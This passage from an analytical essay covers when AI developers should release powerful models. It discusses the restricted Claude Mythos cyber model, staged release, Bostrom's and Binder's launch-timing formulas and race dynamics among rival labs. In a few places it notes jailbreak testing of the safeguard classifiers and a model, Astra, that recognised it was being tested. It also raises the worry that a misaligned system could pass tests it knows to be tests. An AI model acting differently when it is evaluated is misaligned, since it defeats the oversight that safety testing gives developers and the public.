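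Independent critics had better evidence. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* cites a researcher who noticed that the Firefox attacks worked only with some common protections switched off. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that small, cheap models with public weights recovered much of the same analysis when the security firm AISLE tested them on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If attackers could already do this with free models, withholding Mythos would protect very little. But AISLE gave the models a good deal of help, including showing them which code to look at, and recognising a flaw in a chosen passage is far easier than finding it among millions of lines.

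Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding software flaws from exploiting them. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit building, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was much less sure about the model's lead in finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a very heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute also found a step up over earlier models, mainly in multi-stage attacks, but the model could not reliably break into hardened networks without human help. The sceptics were probably right that Anthropic oversold the model's lead in finding flaws, but they were wrong about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*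 (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits as a main reason for restricting it.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie raise a different objection, which would apply even if every claim about the model were true. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they accept that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but object that a private company was choosing which infrastructure to defend first. The partners were mostly large vendors of widely used software. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems got less attention, and an attacker who knew one of those fields could use a model like Mythos to search where Anthropic's engineers would not know to look. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to give outside specialists access and publish its false-alarm rates. The May update supplied some of those rates, but Schneier complained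 in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it about the rest.

### The public version

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying and failing to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request. The UK institute, however, had made progress towards one in a short test. Vetted defenders got the same underlying model without the hacking restrictions, under the name Mythos 5. A government order later interrupted access to both models.

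On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release. Eighteen days later, it said its own were strong enough. The product had changed, with classifiers restricting the hacking ability that had caused the concern. Anthropic did not claim that the world's software had become safe enough in the meantime. Releasing a model on this basis is defensible, but it does not show that society is prepared. The last public figures before the release were still 75 patches for 530 serious flaws.

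### Did the head start help?

The best evidence that it did is Firefox, where the people who found the flaws could also repair them and send the new version to users. Epoch also found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% higher in April and 262% higher in May than in 2025. But Glasswing also brought a surge of money and attention, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

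Nobody has measured whether the head start prevented attacks. VulnCheck found that criminals had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs it attributed to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous. The number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time. Testing which explanation is right would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that attackers could find but defenders had not been warned about, and no one has published such a comparison.

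Many flaws remained. In November, a system that OpenAI built on an unreleased model produced 948 working exploits that gave full control of Linux machines, along with a patch for each flaw, in one run that cost $1.2 million (Markovic, 2026, *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*). The Linux Foundation had by then been a Glasswing partner for seven months. A stronger model had found more to exploit in some of the most closely studied software in the world, so software can only be considered repaired against the models that exist so far.

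A simple calculation shows how much a delay can help. If defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is (1/2)^(*t*/30). For comparison, suppose they repair 14% a month, which is the share of reported serious flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by 22 May. This slower rate is a rough guess, because Anthropic had sent the reports at different times and a patch still has to reach users.

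| Day | Still vulnerable, half repaired each month | Still vulnerable, 14% repaired each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 50% | 86% |
| 60 | 25% | 74% |
| 90 | 12.5% | 64% |

If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards on day 60, attackers can use that one, and the first developer gains almost nothing by withholding its own until day 90. The benefit of the delay is what defenders repaired by day 60, minus what they would have repaired without it. At the faster rate, this is up to 75% of the vulnerable systems. At the slower rate, it is at most 26%, and most systems are still exposed when the rival's model arrives. A developer that wants more from a fixed delay should pay for people to write, check and install patches. Anthropic took a step in this direction in August by announcing a $35 million fund of credits in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities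 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), although credits buy use of the model and do not directly pay maintainers.

The calculation treats all systems as equal, which makes the delay look more useful than it is. The last 12.5% of systems may include the hospitals and small utilities that are slowest to update and least able to cope with an attack.

### The case for gradual release

Many people who accept the dangers still think withholding is a mistake, because society adapts to a technology only after encountering it. On this view, a developer that waits for society to be ready deprives it of the experience it needs to prepare. Schools, courts and employers do not rewrite their rules for a model they have only read about. Companies also learn from how people use their models. OpenAI said in 2019 that what people did with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 would affect whether it released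 the next one.

Withholding a model also makes the next public release a larger jump in capability. By Epoch's figures, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs on a test of complete simulated cyberattacks, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. If Fable 5 had been released without classifiers, the success rate of publicly available models would have jumped from 16.6% to 36.7%, because the public never had Mythos Preview. A longer delay would have made the jump larger, since Anthropic kept improving its models.

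But gradual release needs stages long enough for people to learn something. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard interval between stages, and says serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can also end a gradual release early. In 2022, Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, offered its Stable Diffusion model through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days.

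The more serious problem is that society can't learn to handle some harms by trial and error. If GPT-2 had filled the internet with spam, people would have built better filters. But an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone traced it to an AI model, and no rule made afterward could undo that. Anthropic took this view of biology when it released Fable 5. It was no longer confident that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough, so it had the classifiers divert most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones. The same reasoning applies to an AGI that could copy itself out of its developer's control.

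Supporters of gradual release can answer that weaker models would cause smaller accidents first and give everyone a warning, but this depends on danger rising in small steps. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to build exploits, and Carlini and colleagues say the ability emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The previous model had almost none of it, so Anthropic had no intermediate model to release first.

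A developer can still stage the release by giving some users more access than others. Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users, 46 for people with basic defensive access, and none for those licensed to carry out authorised attacks. A developer can also share a model's results without giving access to the model. One Anthropic product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns only a list of flaws and suggested patches. For cybersecurity, partial access of this kind seems better than full release or complete withholding, because many defenders gain experience while most attackers don't. It does much less to prevent job losses, because those come from permitted use.

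### A condition for ending the wait

Anthropic said in April that it would release models like Mythos once it had good enough safeguards. It did not say how much of the world's software should have been repaired by then, so nobody could tell whether Glasswing was ahead of or behind schedule. OpenAI was a little more specific in 2019. It planned to release the full GPT-2 within months unless its partners' findings or actual misuse changed its mind, so outsiders at least knew that release was the default.

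Security researchers have long worked with firmer terms. Google's Project Zero announced in November that it will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). A slow vendor therefore cannot extend the wait by doing nothing. Setting only a release date would be reckless for an AGI, since defences might not have improved by then, but setting only a target for defences could keep the system closed almost indefinitely. If a developer promised to release once defenders had repaired 90% of vulnerable systems, it would wait about 100 days at the faster rate in the table and about 15 months at the slower one.

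A workable condition would therefore name a target, a date by which the developer must publish the results and justify any further delay, and someone outside the company to check those results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, and such a board could also check the results. The target is hard to set outside cybersecurity. A developer worried about mass unemployment would have to say, before the wait began, what share of displaced workers should have income support, or which laws governments should have passed. Otherwise the developer could call society unprepared indefinitely, and governments would not know what they had to do to change that judgment.

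## Working out how long to wait

While a developer waits to launch an AGI, people die of diseases that the system might have helped to cure, and a nuclear war or a pandemic might come before it can help to prevent one. Delay makes sense only while each extra month of safety work removes more danger from the launch than the month of waiting adds. Researchers have written formulas for this comparison. Developers can't use them to choose a launch date, because nobody knows the numbers to put in, but working through the formulas shows which facts and moral judgements matter most.

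### The simplest model

The simplest model of how long to wait dates from 2021. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credits it to Binder and describes it as a trade-off between a risk that accumulates while people wait and a risk they take once, at launch. The model assumes that a developer can launch an AGI at any time, that a successful launch protects humanity from every other threat to its survival, and that a failed launch causes human extinction.

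The background hazard, *m*, is the yearly probability that something else destroys humanity first. Launch risk, the probability that putting the system into full use causes the catastrophe, starts at *r*₀ and falls at a rate *g* as safety research advances:

*r*(*t*) = *r*₀ · e^(−*gt*)

Humanity survives a wait of *t* years with probability e^(−*mt*), so the chance of a good outcome is:

e^(−*mt*) · (1 − *r*(*t*))

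Per unit of time, waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk by *gr* but adds a chance of *m*(1 − *r*) that another disaster arrives before a launch that would have gone well. Waiting is better as long as the reduction is larger than the added risk. The two are equal when *r* = *m*/(*m* + *g*), so the developer should launch when the launch risk has fallen to that level.

| Background hazard | Safety progress | Launch when risk reaches | Wait, starting from 20% | Chance of a good outcome |
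|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 10% a year | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.1% a year | 100% a year | 0.1% | 5.3 years | 99% |
| 1% a year | 10% a year | 9% | 7.9 years | 84% |

Launching at once would give an 80% chance in every row. (Progress of 100% a year does not eliminate the risk within a year. It is a continuous rate, at which the risk falls by 63% in the first year and by 63% of the remainder in the next.)

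Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. With a hazard of 0.1% and progress of 10%, waiting 10 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 92%, and waiting 20 years raises it to 95%. The chance is still 95% after 50 years. A developer in this position could therefore miss the best date by a decade or more without much harm, but launching immediately would be a serious mistake.

The starting risk affects how long the developer waits, but not the risk level at which it should launch. If the background hazard never falls, the developer should eventually launch, however dangerous the system is, because some other disaster would otherwise destroy humanity sooner or later.

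A background hazard of 1% a year may be too high for humanity, but a government that fears a nuclear attack might think it about right for itself. Such a government counts its own destruction as a total loss even if the rest of the world survives. It would therefore launch an AGI at a risk of 9%, while someone deciding for all of humanity would wait until the risk fell to 1%. The same reasoning applies to a company that expects to go bankrupt before its system is safe.

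Better safety research can bring such a launch forward. If a published technique cut the launch risk from 20% to 5%, the threatened government would launch immediately, while a planner acting for humanity would still wait another 16 years. Without the technique, the government would have launched eight years later at a 9% risk, so the earlier launch is safer. But the technique would still have done harm if other countries could have used those eight years to persuade the government to wait longer.

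### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom became known for arguing that preventing human extinction matters enormously because so many people could live in the future. In his 2026 paper, he instead asks which launch date would be best for people alive now, a viewpoint philosophers call person-affecting. The paper is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which Bostrom does not sharply distinguish from AGI.

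Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will be fatal without it. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon but might die first. A world without superintelligence is not safe either, since by Bostrom's count 170,000 people die every day.

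The paper first compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence defeated ageing, everyone might have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. With a launch risk of *x*, launching now gives people an average of (1 − *x*) · 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%.

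More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly probability of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching now then increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, a successful launch would give an average of 176 years and the limit would be 77%.

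### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom then lets the developer wait while safety improves. Expected life after a wait of *t* years consists of the years people live before the launch plus those they live afterwards if they survive both the wait and the launch:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *r*(*t*))/*m*₁

This is highest when launch risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *g*), which is close to Binder's rule because *m*₁ is tiny. Yet if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the developer should launch when the risk falls to about 19%, compared with about 1% in the first row of the earlier table. The threshold is higher because Bostrom's background hazard includes every individual's death, which comes to 2.5% a year if people have an average of 40 years left. Binder's model counts only disasters that end humanity, perhaps 0.1% a year.

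The next table gives some of Bostrom's results. Where discounting changes the answer, the brackets show the best wait for someone who values each year of life 3% less than the year before.

| Launch risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None (29.1 years) | 14.3 years (75.8 years) |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
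| 50% | 6.8 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast progress in safety research shortens the wait because the work is soon done. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because people would die while waiting for a small improvement. A developer whose safety research is failing may therefore calculate that it should launch sooner, at a risk of 20% or even 50%. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the calculation.

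Discounting matters because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom also finds that the waits are shorter for people who would consider life after the launch twice as good, and longer for people who value an extra decade less when they already expect a very long life. With both adjustments and the 3% discount, the wait is 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress.

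Bostrom's formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant hazard of 2.5% a year means that 2.5% of people die in the first year of waiting. The current rate is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive today are decades from old age. At 10% progress, putting 0.75% into the same formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to 6%. The wait from a starting risk of 20% then grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but still around a decade. So even someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to wait than the table suggests.

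### Building quickly, then pausing

Safety research may not advance at a steady pace. Before an AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have an AGI, they can test it under safeguards, watch how it fails and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this stage, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

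In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work reduces launch risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the AGI is ready, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on. A starting risk of 20% falls to about 14% in the first 3.6 months and to about 10% after 1.3 years. Another five years would bring it only to 8%, so the best pause is 1.3 years. From a starting risk of 5% the best pause is 3.6 months, and from 80% it is 6.3 years. Each pause ends at a point where Bostrom assumes safety progress slows. Because the rates are illustrative, the results support pausing while progress is fast, but they are not evidence that fast progress will last about a year.

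If researchers learn fastest with the finished system, building it sooner may be better for people now alive. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. If the developer could build it immediately, the best plan by Bostrom's calculation would be to do so, then pause for 1.3 years before launching. The launch would still come 3.7 years earlier than if the developer had neither sped up nor paused. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It works only if the rush does not make the system more dangerous and the developer does pause.

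Six researchers proposed nearly the opposite in July 2026. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen, who both helped write the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year, to give society more time to solve the problems it brings. Their proposal would slow the work before the system exists, when Bostrom expects a year of delay to improve safety less than it would afterwards. Its advantage is that it doesn't rely on a company to hold back a finished product. A developer that already has an AGI can no longer choose this, only how long to pause.

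In another version of Bostrom's model, the developer uses safety tests to decide when to launch. It considers seven launch risks between 1% and 99% equally likely and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% launch risk fails 20% of the time. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduced the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortened the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly increased the risk.

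Setting the launch date by evidence is better than fixing it in advance, but the calculation assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. OpenAI's Astra often recognised that it was in a test. A misaligned system that did the same could pass repeatedly, and the developer would launch it too early, wrongly confident that it was safe.

### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom does not always recommend a pause. If one comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work may move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes that governments exempt from the rules. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively afterwards. A pause also leaves people exposed to dangers from existing AI that a stronger system might have reduced.

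A pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Each new group of leaders might also be fairly young and healthy, with personal reasons to wait for decades. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, and he worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body.

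For this reason Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead. Such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, and it needs no new enforcement agency. Neither timing formula includes rivals, although competition can reverse the usual advice to delay under uncertainty, as Tan argues of the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

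Many critics object to counting only people now alive. Surgery risks only the patient's life, but a failed launch could also kill the patient's children and prevent all later generations. In the discussion beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was not defending this person-affecting view as correct. He considers it one part of a more complicated morality and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

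In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom anticipates this answer and calls it a way of denying responsibility for reckless advice. Bostrom's paper does say it supports no particular policy, but it also presents surgery as the appropriate analogy without limiting that claim to people who ignore future generations. Policymakers who remember the analogy could easily forget the condition.

Another objection is that an average doesn't show how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the launch risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader replied with a deal that would kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call this monstrous, but the simple formula treats it exactly like Bostrom's gamble, a 97% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom's gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about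 the future, because in the reader's version some people survive to have descendants.

Bostrom answered that the simple model is meant to show that launching increases life expectancy up to a risk of 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. But the table in his paper that gives this limit is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes the two easy to confuse. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers match. That distinction is weak for a developer deciding whether to launch, because the developer would be causing the risk, not just allowing it. The objection also applies at lower risks. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to 32%.

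Haggstrom's main complaint is about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had replied to a similar comment that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still analyse the options to inform that decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a developer to act on the result without asking anyone.

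Bostrom's own analysis makes consent more important, because no single launch date is best for everyone. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and would generally benefit from an earlier launch, while young and comfortable people can wait longer. Not everyone wants what the formula maximises, either. Haggstrom expects most people would find it absurd to risk extinction for a thousand-year life, though this is a guess. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study shows that old people value staying alive, but nobody asked them about risking other people's lives.

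Critics also point out that Bostrom's central tables leave out other ways to extend life. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing, fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom agrees, and calculates that a large fall in death rates would lengthen the best pause, in some cases from about one year to six. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. He also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent enslavement by whoever controls the system. Including them would count against an early launch.

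Finally, both formulas assume that launch risk falls as time passes, but it falls only if people do the safety research and the problems turn out to be solvable. Bostrom tries many rates of progress, including zero, and lets the rate vary over time. This shows how much the rate matters, but not how to achieve it. A developer that announced a two-year delay and moved its safety staff to other products would incur the harms of waiting without reducing the launch risk.

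### Counting future generations

Someone who gives future people the same weight as living ones will usually wait much longer. Ordinary deaths during the wait are still tragedies, but humanity survives them, while a failed launch might end humanity. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. In Binder's model, with a background hazard of 0.1% and a starting launch risk of 20%, the best wait is 30 years at 10% progress and 79 years at 1%. In Bostrom's table, the best choice for the same starting risk and 1% progress is to launch at once.

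These delays would be terrible for many living people. At the present rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a 30-year wait. An AGI could not save all of them, and might save few for many years, since new treatments take time to test and distribute. But if it could cure ageing, choosing to wait would mean giving up many lives for a better chance that humanity has a future.

Few people hold either view in its pure form. One reader reworked Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Expected life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. If existing people care about their descendants even this much, the case for launching quickly largely disappears.

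Commenters disagreed about how much people care about future people. Some pointed to falling birth rates, public debt and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Others answered that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste over decades or centuries. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they served their present citizens than all possible future people. He may be right, but their behavior does not settle what a developer ought to do when its decision could affect everyone who might ever live.

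### The numbers nobody has

The most important unknown is how fast launch risk falls during a wait. Without knowing this rate, a developer can't tell whether bad news about safety research is a reason to wait longer or to launch sooner, because the answer depends on the rate and on whose lives the developer counts. Nobody has measured how much safer a finished system becomes for each month its developer holds it back. Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's simulated office work, but they are different models, and most misbehaviour of that kind is nothing like a catastrophe.

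Launch risk is almost as uncertain. Bostrom's tests usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so a developer could not use them to check whether the risk had fallen to 6%, let alone 1%. The background hazard is also a guess, and it may change. Near-AGI systems could raise it by helping people make weapons, while defenders given a head start could lower it.

Suspending an AGI weakens Bostrom's case for a short pause, because much of that case depends on studying the system. Researchers can examine a suspended AGI's weights, but they must run it to see how it behaves or to get its help with safety work. Nobody knows how much of the expected safety windfall would remain if no copies were running. If launch risk fell by only 5% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes in some scenarios before AGI exists, a wait of 1.3 years would reduce it from 20% to just under 19%, instead of to about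 10%. About 80 million people would die during that time. A complete shutdown would therefore add little safety relative to the lives lost during it, unless researchers made progress on other systems or society used the time to prepare.

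## Allowing for rivals, theft and copying

A developer that keeps its AGI switched off cannot stop a rival from building an equally capable system a few months later and using it immediately. People would then face the same danger, perhaps from a less careful company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised this objection to any American slowdown in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. The objection is serious, but it assumes that the rival is close behind, that its system would be more dangerous, and that launching first would protect people from it.

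### Why racing makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

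A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has a more dangerous system, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

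*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions.

A developer that already leads is closer to another version of the model, in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Let *Δ* be the leader's margin over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety below *s* − *Δ*. Winning would then be worth less than *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as *es* is no more than *Δ*, so the leader can afford a safety level of:

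*s* = *Δ*/*e*

The leader uses up some of its lead by being cautious. Halving the enmity between the teams lets it add as much safety as doubling its lead would, up to the maximum safety level of 1.

The next table uses the formulas with *µ* set to 2. At this value, dropping every precaution gives a team an advantage equal to half the difference in capability between the least and most capable teams possible.

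| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. By this reasoning, a company that publishes its test scores may make its competitors less careful. However, when capability matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

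The model ends when the first team finishes, so it doesn't cover a team that builds an AGI and declines to use it. It explains why a developer may have an unsafe system when deciding whether to use it, but not what the developer should do next.

### Does restraint only buy time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2022 that restraint only postpones the problem. As computers get cheaper and algorithms improve, weaker and weaker groups become able to build what only the leaders can build today. Even if every leading developer held back, someone else would eventually build AGI unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. On this view, a delay helps only if people use the time well. Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to aim for the least powerful AGI that could stop the next project from destroying the world.

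Other writers on AI safety call this dilemma the deployment problem. A careful developer that launches hastily may cause the catastrophe itself, but if it waits too long, a careless one may launch first. These writers usually recommend holding a system back until there is good evidence that it is safe, then using it quickly for defence, such as by repairing software, speeding up safety research and helping governments detect dangerous projects elsewhere. Careful developers would then stay strong enough, as a group, to contain careless ones. But almost every developer believes it is careful, and a company that overrates its own safety will take this argument as a reason to launch.

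Some people conclude instead that the leading companies should shut down even if their rivals don't. They argue that nobody, in China or California, knows how to build a superhuman AI that would not kill everyone, so launching one before a rival does would save no one. They add that a few companies unusually determined to build AGI have driven most of the progress, so closing them might slow the field by years.

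Critics of the second claim argued in 2023 that most inventions had several inventors working at about the same time, and that the researchers and chips would move elsewhere. This argument is much stronger now that several Chinese companies publish models not far behind the best American ones. The first claim doesn't depend on who would take over, but it depends on a bad outcome being close to certain. Someone who thinks a launch has an 80% chance of going well under one company and a 60% chance under its rivals will see stopping alone as a bad bet, as one commenter argues beneath StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

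Researchers at the same company can disagree about this. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but believed it was trying its best.

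### How long a leader should wait

The timing formulas for a single developer leave out rivals, but a small example can add one. Suppose that the leader's launch risk starts at 20% and halves every six months, so that after *t* months it is:

*r*(*t*) = 20% · (1/2)^(*t*/6)

A rival will launch as soon as its own system is ready, at a risk of 30%. Whoever launches first settles the outcome.

If the leader knows that its lead is exactly six months, it should wait until just before the rival is ready and launch at a risk of about 10%. Now suppose the lead is equally likely to be anything from three to nine months. For waits in that range, the rival has launched first with probability (*t* − 3)/6, so the total risk is:

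((9 − *t*)/6) · *r*(*t*) + ((*t* − 3)/6) · 30%

| Leader's planned wait | Leader's own launch risk | Total risk if the lead is known to be six months | Total risk if the lead is three to nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 months | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 months | 13% | 13% | 15% |
| Just under 6 months | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 9 months | 7% | 30% | 30% |

The best wait is now three months, which carries a risk of about 14%. A fourth month would cut the leader's risk by about 1.5 percentage points, but it would give the rival a one-in-six chance of launching first at more than double the risk. When the lead is unknown, waiting six months, the best choice for a known lead, is no better than launching at once.

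How long the leader should wait also depends on the rival's safety. If the rival would launch at a risk below about 24%, the leader should wait longer than three months. Sharing safety research with the rival can therefore let the leader wait longer, provided the research doesn't also speed the rival up.

The example's result depends mostly on the assumption that a successful launch by the leader makes the rival's system harmless. If it doesn't, and the leader launches with a 10% chance of catastrophe and the rival later launches with a 30% chance, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 · 0.7, or 37%, compared with 30% if the leader had never launched. Launching would lower the total risk only if the leader's system reduced the danger from the rival's to below about 22%. A developer that defends a launch by saying that someone else will build the same thing should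 therefore explain how its own system would reduce the danger from the other one, since selling access to it as a general assistant would not obviously do so.

### How long leads last

StanislavKrym quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has an interest in stressing how close the race is, because it makes Anthropic's delays look more generous, but results on public tests also suggest a close race. Google and Anthropic came close to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 within about eleven weeks of its release.

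The gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, matters most for misuse, because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated this gap at about three months on average. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and remain some months behind. Averages over many tests can hide longer leads in particular skills. Such leads are hard to measure even after the fact, as the wide range in Epoch's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview showed.

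A developer deciding whether to wait knows less than this, because rivals don't announce everything they have. OpenAI revealed its stronger, unreleased model only when it published a mathematical proof. A company that compared itself with Astra, the best model on sale, would have overestimated its lead over OpenAI. The example's range of three to nine months may therefore be too optimistic for two American companies.

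Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Faster progress means a rival can close a given gap in capability in fewer months. A leader that uses its AGI for research may pull further ahead, but one that suspends the system gives up that advantage, and its lead then shrinks as fast as the rival can advance.

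### Theft and distillation

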